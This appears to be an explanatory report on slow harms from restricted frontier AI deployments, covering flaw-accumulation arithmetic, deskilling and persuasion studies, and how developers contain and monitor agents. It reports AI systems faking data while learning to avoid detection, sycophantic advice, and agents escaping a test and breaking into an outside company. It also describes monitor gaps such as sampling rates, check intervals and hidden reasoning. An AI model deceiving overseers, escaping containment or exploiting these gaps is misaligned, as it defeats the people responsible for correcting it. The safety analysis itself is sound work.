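A simple calculation shows how flaws pile up. Customers accept N pieces of work a month, and a share e of them contains a flaw. Routine checks catch a share d of these flaws straight away. The rest join a stock of hidden flaws, and each month people find and repair a share r of that stock. The stock stops growing when repairs equal new arrivals, which happens when

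hidden flaws = N × e × (1 − d) / r.

All the numbers below are invented, and the flaw rate e is 0.2 per cent throughout.

| Case | Work accepted a month (N) | Share caught at once (d) | Monthly repair rate (r) | Hidden flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 90% | 5% | 40 |
| Volume doubles | 20,000 | 90% | 5% | 80 |
| Detection also falls | 20,000 | 80% | 5% | 160 |
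| Repair also slows | 20,000 | 80% | 2.5% | 320 |

In the starting case, 20 flaws arrive each month, and the checks catch 18 and miss two. In the third case, 40 arrive and the checks miss eight, so the hidden stock ends up four times as large. An operator that doubled its volume would need to catch 95 per cent of flaws to keep the hidden stock at 40. A better model would also help, because halving the flaw rate halves the stock.

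A chart of flaws found per piece of work may mislead the operator. At first, routine checks find 18 flaws per 10,000 pieces of work. After volume doubles and detection falls to 80 per cent, they find only 16 per 10,000. The chart would show an improvement while the stock of hidden flaws was on its way to quadrupling.

A similar chart appears in Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a hypothetical story about misaligned AI. In the story, some systems fake data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one, and companies use it for a while before they find out. The developers then train the systems against such behaviour, and incidents become rarer, but only because the systems are more careful not to get caught. In the calculation, reviewers with too much to read produce the same reassuring trend without any deception. An operator could distinguish better work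 from weaker checks by planting known flaws in some of the work and counting how many the reviewers find.

The formula treats all flaws as equal and equally easy to find. In practice, people tend to find the obvious ones first, so the repair rate probably falls as the remaining flaws get older. If nobody looks for old flaws, r is zero and the stock keeps growing.

### Skill, dependence and influence

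Checks and repairs depend on people who can recognise bad work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will replace workers, which may be well before it can. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop in government. Officials treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, and each time the institution becomes worse at exercising judgement. Eventually people keep the formal authority to overrule the AI but lack the expertise to challenge it.

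A vetted customer's security team could lose its skills in the same way, without anyone intending harm. Its engineers might write patches at first and later only review the model's, until after a few years new recruits had never written one. The team would probably catch fewer flaws and repair old ones more slowly, as in the last row of the table. It would also find the model harder to give up, which is an ordinary commercial version of Conitzer's worry about a society that cannot cope when its AI shuts down.

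However, the security team might not lose anything that matters. People who stop doing arithmetic by hand can become good at more difficult work, and supervising AI may be a skilled job in itself. That depends on how supervisors learn to recognise errors they have never had to avoid themselves. Restricting access means fewer people face this problem, but vetted customers tend to be specialists whose work protects many others.

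Influence on beliefs is harder to classify. A model that learned during training to win approval might tell managers what they want to hear. This is a mild form of misalignment if its developers wanted honest advice, but if they wanted satisfied customers above all, the model is doing what they intended and they are at fault. A model could also overrate one kind of security risk because its training data overstated that risk. No single recommendation would look strange, but 200 customers would make the same mistake, and they could not discover it by comparing the advice they received.

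Restricted systems reach fewer people than public chatbots, so they are less likely to change what a whole population believes. But they may still advise people whose decisions matter a great deal, such as those who run power grids or banks. Christiano describes influence-seeking systems that make sensible recommendations at first so that people consult them more widely. From outside, this would look the same as an honest adviser gaining a good reputation, and a permitted channel is meant to carry good advice.

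### Advantage for those with access

A developer that restricts a useful model gives its approved customers something their rivals cannot buy. Those customers can work faster, win more business and spend some of the profit on more AI. If the vetting favours organisations with lawyers and compliance staff, large companies will get access more easily. The developer also gains, because it decides who may compete with the best tools.

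In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes how unequal access lets the benefits of AI collect among a few people, companies and countries, which can use them to gain still more power. He argues only that the extreme outcomes, such as monopolies, totalitarian governments and a handful of dominant states, are plausible enough to deserve attention. He adds that wealth protects people from harm, so those best placed to fix a problem may be the last to feel it. For example, someone who can pay for a private hospital has less reason to notice when AI failures shut down a public one.

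Unlike in the other three mechanisms, the restriction itself causes the harm here. Better alignment does not prevent it, since a model that does exactly what its customers want is worth more to them. The harm from the kind of restricted product now on sale is easy to exaggerate, because finding and fixing flaws in widely used software protects people who have no access to the model, and an advantage disappears once competitors copy or match the capability.

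Wider access would spread the benefits but make vetting less selective. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. This supports restricting access, but only if the human work actually happens. A single approved customer running 1,000 copies with two supervisors would not provide it.

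### Slow adoption and the chance to correct

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they expected AI to change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improved. Companies first have to turn a model into products, and people then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign them around it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

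Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis warning tool from the health software company Epic did well in Epic's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the infection. Failures like this make buyers cautious and lead regulators to act. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

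In terms of the calculation, they argue that volume grows slowly enough for detection and repair to keep up. This seems plausible for an average hospital or law firm, but the average is a poor guide to a small group of expert customers who applied for a powerful model because they already had work for it. The early Mythos customers, for instance, found software flaws much faster than patches appeared. The sepsis tool supports both sides, because its weakness did come to light, but only after hospitals were already using it.

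*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic for a more general reason, which is that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, a growing incentive to solve it, and better AI to help them. It therefore recommends leaving most of the work until the problem begins to appear, and concentrating for now on sudden dangers that would leave no time to respond. Jedlička also expects people to respond, but not necessarily calmly or gradually. Societies can split into hostile camps over a new technology or turn against it suddenly, so an operator might see no public reaction for three years and then face a ban.

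### When correction fails

Correction depends on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to its cause and having the means to fix it. Signs of harm can appear too late for this. In the invented example, suppose a service has settled at 40 hidden flaws when its volume doubles and its detection rate falls to 80 per cent. The number of hidden flaws rises to about 57 after three months and 95 after a year, and eventually approaches 160. A review at three months would miss most of the increase. Christiano also points out that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one as a warning of something worse.

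People also need something to compare the present with. Kulveit and colleagues note that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a social system serves human interests. A company has the same problem if it never measured how well its engineers found flaws before they had the model, because this is hard to measure once everyone uses AI. Keeping a small team that works without the model would provide a comparison, at some cost.

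The victims may be too scattered to complain effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they compare cars with social media. When a brake fails, its maker is obvious and loses reputation at once. Researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users, and regulators have been slow to act. Flaws in software patches are more like brake failures, since investigators can often trace a break-in to a particular piece of code. The case for natural correction is weakest for loss of skill and changes in belief, which are more like the effects of social media.

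A harm that everyone can see may still continue if it is hard to stop using the AI that causes it. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, and Bales expects the same of any group that gives up AI on its own. A customer that has dismissed its specialists cannot quickly stop using a model, and its supplier would lose revenue if the customer stopped. These obstacles grow over time, so withdrawal may be most difficult by the time the harm is clear.

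*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than one. Much of the work of managing it therefore has to happen after release, in how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can detect. For restricted products, the network would need data from customers about flaws, staffing and reliance on the model, which many customers would have commercial reasons to keep private.

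## Studies of slow harm from everyday AI use

Researchers have little data from customers of restricted models, so they have looked for slow harm in hospitals, software projects, ordinary conversations with chatbots and paid online experiments.

### Doctors with and without detection software

During a colonoscopy, AI software can flag possible polyps while the doctor examines the bowel. A doctor who gets used to this might look less carefully when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues tested this in 2025 with records from four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. They compared 795 from the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 from the three months after.

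The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. That is a large drop for three months, but nobody had assigned patients at random. If doctors kept the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining examinations even if their skill had not changed. A seasonal change in the mix of patients could have had the same effect.

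In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
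|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group after adjusting for differences between patients. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cited a separate study by Okumura and colleagues as similarly reassuring.

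The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against skill loss than it appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no control group, so a change over time could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one. Together, the studies leave skill loss among experienced doctors possible but unproven.

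### Programmers who learn with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library new to all of them. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year. Each completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

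In a trial published by Anthropic, the group using AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result, which makes it a little more credible.

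Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, and the ones who asked questions may have been keener to learn. The trial also tested beginners on one library straight after a short exercise, so an operator can't use it to predict whether a security engineer with ten years' experience will forget how to read code.

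*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) added a second test 48 hours later. Immediately after the session, 85 per cent of the 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of the 29 who had used it. Two days later the figures were 65 and 45 per cent, and 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line. On one task, however, the students without AI had worked nearly twice as long. They may have remembered more because they spent more time with the code, and an employer might buy AI to reduce that time.

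*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed working developers about 26 activities and experiences. They said that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger or read documentation, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that developers can keep fixing bugs while getting less practice at working out the cause themselves.

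### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed as output grew at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

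| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI adoption probably accounts for only part of this, because developers chose when to start and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He et al. compared each developer with their own past record and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

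Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. If the earlier percentages apply to early 2025, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes by the end, but about nine times as many changes had no human review.

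He and colleagues compared changes made by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. The loss of review was spread across the company's work, most of which AI was writing by then, rather than concentrated in AI-written changes.

Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations that develop AI. Changes with traceable AI involvement usually had a lower rate of human review than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may explain it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many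 agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person and an AI together were closed without explicit review. Such changes went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with no ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written by people alone. Both analyses count formal reviews, so they miss careful reading that leaves no record.

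### Why reverts stayed flat

At the software company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. The share among a developer's own pull requests did not rise after that developer adopted AI. Reverts should have become more common if reviewers were letting more bad code through. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

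This is evidence against a rapid build-up of flaws. With so many more changes going in without a person reading them, a sharp rise in serious mistakes would have caused failures that customers and engineers noticed. Automated reviewers may have offset the extra volume by catching much of what people used to catch, or the newer models may have offset it by making fewer mistakes.

But people revert code only after they notice a problem, and those who read less code may notice fewer problems. Many flaws also do no visible damage at first. A program with a security hole runs normally until an attacker finds the hole, and badly organised code causes no trouble until somebody has to change it.

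Timing makes this worse. Much of the company's AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended in April 2026, because the share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025. If people find and repair 5 per cent of hidden flaws a month, the rate invented for the earlier example, about one hidden flaw in 40 would surface within two weeks and about a quarter within six months.

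Developers may also repair a flaw with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could mean that AI-written code contains more bugs, or that engineers had time to fix old ones. Without data from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell which. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. An independent audit of a random sample of accepted changes would have been much more informative than another year of revert rates.

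### Persuasion that fades

Large randomised experiments have tested how AI influences beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

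AI moved opinions by nearly 13 points relative to the control group. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Without that limit, it sent 294 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The limit reduced this to about 12 claims. This gives some support to making a contained system safer by narrowing its permitted channel. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by nearly ten points. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. A persuader's share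 of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that it had lied or made things up.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level that could have been zero. In the fourth experiment, people who had just talked to the AI gave a charity about 15 pence more from a £1 bonus than people who had just talked to professional fundraisers. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

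One conversation has little lasting effect, which is reassuring for a system that advises someone once, but an employee may consult the same model every day. Ten conversations with a lasting effect of 1.9 points each would total 19 points if the effects added up, but the total would stay near 1.9 if each conversation only refreshed the effect of the first. No participant had such prolonged contact with one persuader on one question, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave this to future work. The study's other main limitation is that they told the AI to persuade and paid strangers to take part. An assistant that helps with someone's work usually has no such instruction, and its user can check some of its advice against results.

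### Dependence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied AI use outside experiments, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

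Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Typically, a user asked the model to confirm a suspicion, the model did so, and the user built on the answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The study looked separately for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message that the AI wrote for them and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

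The more dependence on the chatbot a conversation showed, the more often it also showed a risk of distorted beliefs, judgements or actions. In severe cases of dependence, users asked what to do before almost every action and became distressed at the thought of losing access. This correlation does not establish that dependence causes the risk, because people in crisis may both rely on a chatbot more and be easier to mislead.

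Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so training a model on such ratings could reinforce the behaviour. Among rated conversations, the share with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is uncertain because the people giving feedback may have changed.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. The low figure for software is only partly reassuring for operators of restricted models, because some of the difference comes from the method. The first filter discarded purely technical work, and the rating scheme treated handing over technical tasks as harmless, so an engineer who accepted 50 patches without reading them would probably not have been counted.

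The AI ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A bigger limitation for studying slow harm is that the researchers saw conversations one at a time, so they could not follow a person over a year of use.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

A profession can also lose skills if employers stop hiring beginners. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring. Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs that AI can do can often be done from home, where juniors may be harder to train. *The Broken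 Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, and found that when both effects were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained while that of AI shrank sharply. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, though it narrows when they account for education, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Even if AI did cause the gap, these figures would point only to a future shortage of experienced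 reviewers and could not show that review has already become worse.

### Testing a restricted deployment

Most of these studies cover weeks or months of AI use, and the experiments on programmers cover only a session or two. The software company's records cover 28 months, but heavy AI use came late in that period. The chatbots and coding tools studied were generally available, and no study isolates the effect of a restricted deployment. Harm in a restricted deployment could be smaller, because vetted customers tend to employ experts who already have the skills that beginners fail to acquire. It could also be larger, because a stronger model will more often produce work that even experts struggle to check.

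A developer with a queue of approved customers could find out:

1. It approves a group of organisations and draws lots to decide which of them start at once and which start after six, 12 or 18 months.
2. Before anyone has access, engineers at every organisation search code for planted flaws without using AI. Researchers record how many they find, how long they take and whether their repairs work.
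3. Every three months, the engineers repeat the exercise without AI, on new code of similar difficulty.
4. Independent reviewers search a random sample of each organisation's accepted work for flaws, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. They examine the same sample again a year later, when more of its flaws may have come to light.

The lottery would let researchers separate the effect of a better model from the effect of longer use. He and colleagues could not do this because new models arrived at their company just as developers were using AI more. With staggered starts, organisations with 18 months' experience and organisations with six would be using the same model in the same month. Researchers could use the operator's usage logs to measure how heavily each organisation relied on it.

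If the share of planted flaws that engineers found fell from 80 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 290 attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, assuming that the attempts were independent. Engineers on the same team learn from one another, so the real number would be higher. Organisations waiting for access would still be using public models, so the comparison would measure the additional effect of restricted access. The operator needs to know that effect, but the study would miss harm that public models also cause.

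It would be hard to justify withholding a defensive tool from an organisation such as a hospital under attack, so the lottery should cover only customers who would have had to wait anyway. The regular exercises could distort the result, because engineers who practise without AI every three months may keep skills they would otherwise lose. To measure that effect, researchers could test some teams only at the beginning and end of the study.

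## How operators isolate, monitor and limit these systems

Until a developer runs such a study, operators have to manage slow harm with safeguards they built mainly against escape and misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic described theirs in documents between August and November 2026. Each company chose what to disclose, and outsiders have confirmed little of it. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess parts of its safety work. One of them, the evaluation group METR, will examine OpenAI's monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A researcher interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the assessors' access very narrow.

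The layers are easiest to understand by following one job. Suppose a security firm with vetted access asks an agent to find flaws in a client's payment software. The agent will work for several hours, run programs and write a report. The example combines information from two companies because OpenAI has published most about models in training and in use by its own staff, while Anthropic has published most about customers. Several of OpenAI's figures apply to its research and are not promises about a customer's job.

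### Approval before the job starts

The developer first approves the firm. Anthropic does this through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In the cybersecurity programme, customers apply for a tier that amounts to a stated purpose, such as repairing their own systems or attacking a client's with permission. The stated purpose gives the reviewer grounds to refuse, and it could also help a monitor later, because whether an action is alarming can depend on its purpose. For example, attacking a bank's login page is normal work for a firm that the bank has hired to test it, but not for a customer who applied to fix its own code.

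The approval applies to the whole organisation, so anyone who steals one of its access keys can use the system too. It does little to restrict the particular job, so the firm could use the agent for a different client without asking Anthropic again.

OpenAI controls its own research more tightly by authorising each job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November. A researcher's job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.

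A commercial version could record the client, the permitted targets and the expected length of each job. A monitor could then compare the agent's behaviour with these precise details. This would add work for a developer that already has a queue of applicants, but the developer could reduce it by approving routine kinds of job in advance and examining only the unusual ones.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

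### Classifiers and weaker models

Once the job starts, safety classifiers examine the firm's requests, though they block fewer of them than they would for the public. Fable passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, so a customer whose harmless request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, while a customer whose request was rightly blocked gets only what the weaker model can provide. The loss to ordinary users may be small. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6 per cent with its safeguards on in a benchmark of scientific work by agents, compared with 75.3 per cent for Mythos.

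In a job that takes several hours, the weaker model's answer may become part of the finished work. A mistake in that answer could add to the hidden flaws, and the reviewer might assume that the stronger model wrote the whole work. Operators could prevent that assumption by marking in the final report which parts came from the weaker model.

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss a harmful plan that a user has split into harmless-looking requests. A stricter classifier would catch some of these plans, but it would also block more of the legitimate work that customers pay for.

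### Sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters

OpenAI surrounds a model in training with a sandbox, a virtual machine, and network and cloud perimeters. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. An agent that exploits a flaw in that operating system, such as Copy Fail, controls only the virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the real computer. The network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

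In 2017, Babcock and colleagues recommended containing AI systems with barriers of different kinds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds the design rule that breaking into one job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Engineers removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permissions that were always on. They also isolated ordinary software that processes an agent's output, because the agent might compromise it through that output.

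A sealed cluster may still need a few connections, for example to check logins or record measurements. OpenAI kept some of these connections after July, when its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own test agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

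The security firm's agent could not work under those conditions, because it has to reach the client's software. OpenAI's own employees also need more connections than its researchers do. IT之家 reports that they let models use the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI depends more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI therefore applies its strongest isolation during training, before anyone pays for the models' output, and loosens it as the models do more useful work.

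### Monitoring the agent at work

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that runs lightweight checks on a large amount of activity, then examines suspicious cases more intensively.

The check that needs the least compute uses activation probes. As a model produces each token, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that searches these for patterns associated with bad behaviour, so it can work even if the model writes nothing about its intentions. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms.

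OpenAI is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, so it also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they do not flag to the next check. Random sampling is better suited to catching a repeated pattern than a single escape. If the probes missed a new kind of bad behaviour in 100 separate jobs, and the sample were drawn job by job, about five of those jobs would go to the next check, and the chance that at least one did would be over 99 per cent. If the behaviour happened only once, the chance would be 5 per cent.

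Next, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal work with Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that for this work the reviewer checks at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Because an agent might work for a long time between those points, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

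An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects the agent's actual plans. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines from September advise developers not to show this reasoning to automated graders. A model penalized for writing down a bad plan might learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can change the record.

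If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent takes over. This is full trajectory monitoring, because the investigator can read the monitored agent's whole history across all its context windows and reconstruct the order of events. It can also run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has separate investigators for breaches that may need intervention and for behaviour that its researchers want to study.

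In the payment job, the reviewer might see the agent use a valid password and find nothing wrong. The investigator could look back two hours and discover that the password came from another client's file.

For sensitive jobs, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person. An agent that misreported its actions would also have to tamper with the network logs to make them match.

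This monitoring is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference (running a trained model to produce output) being monitored. The estimate covers training and evaluation work, and OpenAI notes that the cost varies substantially between jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a spokesperson said the company will not pass the cost directly to customers. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a competitor that skipped the monitoring would still save about $20,000 for every $100,000 it spent on computing for agents.

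OpenAI's monitoring is broad but incomplete. OpenAI says that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, it monitors every evaluation, every setting in which the model uses tools, and every run of reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for good results. By November it was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external deployments, but a customer would still need to ask whether those include the service it is buying.

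### Why most alerts are false

A very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose an operator runs a million jobs and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the monitor's accuracy.

| Jobs | Number | Share flagged | Alerts |
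|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | about 1,010 |

About 10 of the 1,010 alerts, or 1 per cent, are real. A person who spends half an hour on each alert will need 505 hours to review them all, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work. After dismissing 99 false alarms, that person may read the next alert less carefully.

This is a strong reason to put automated investigators between the first monitor and the human responders. If an investigator keeps 95 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, the responders receive about 19 alerts, roughly half of them real. However, the system then misses an average of 0.6 harmful jobs per million instead of 0.1. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, but the calculation holds only if the investigator is just as accurate with an agent that is trying to deceive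 it.

Vetted security customers are harder to monitor because their legitimate work looks like an attack. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of penetration testers' jobs, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million jobs. The operator could loosen the monitor for these customers, but they also have access to the most dangerous capabilities. Better information about each job's purpose would help more than changing the monitor's threshold.

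Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real figures. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed how often it uses Control Room to stop jobs or how many false alerts have led to an intervention.

### From an alert to a stopped job

OpenAI's best-known figure is that Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. This excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, for which OpenAI gave separate targets.

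| Step | Target | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Review the agent's latest work | 30 minutes, not yet fully in place | After the previous review |
| Issue an alert | 30 minutes | When the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity |
| Rule out a false alarm, or pause the activity | 30 minutes | When responders receive a top-priority alert |
| Prevent further model output | 35 seconds | When Control Room receives the order to stop |

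If every step took its full target time, about an hour and a half would pass between the agent's action and the end of its output. Responses can be faster. In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged an escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But the job did not stop automatically as expected, and staff had to shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

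When a monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible, but a team under pressure to finish a training run may be too quick to call the evidence of a false alarm conclusive.

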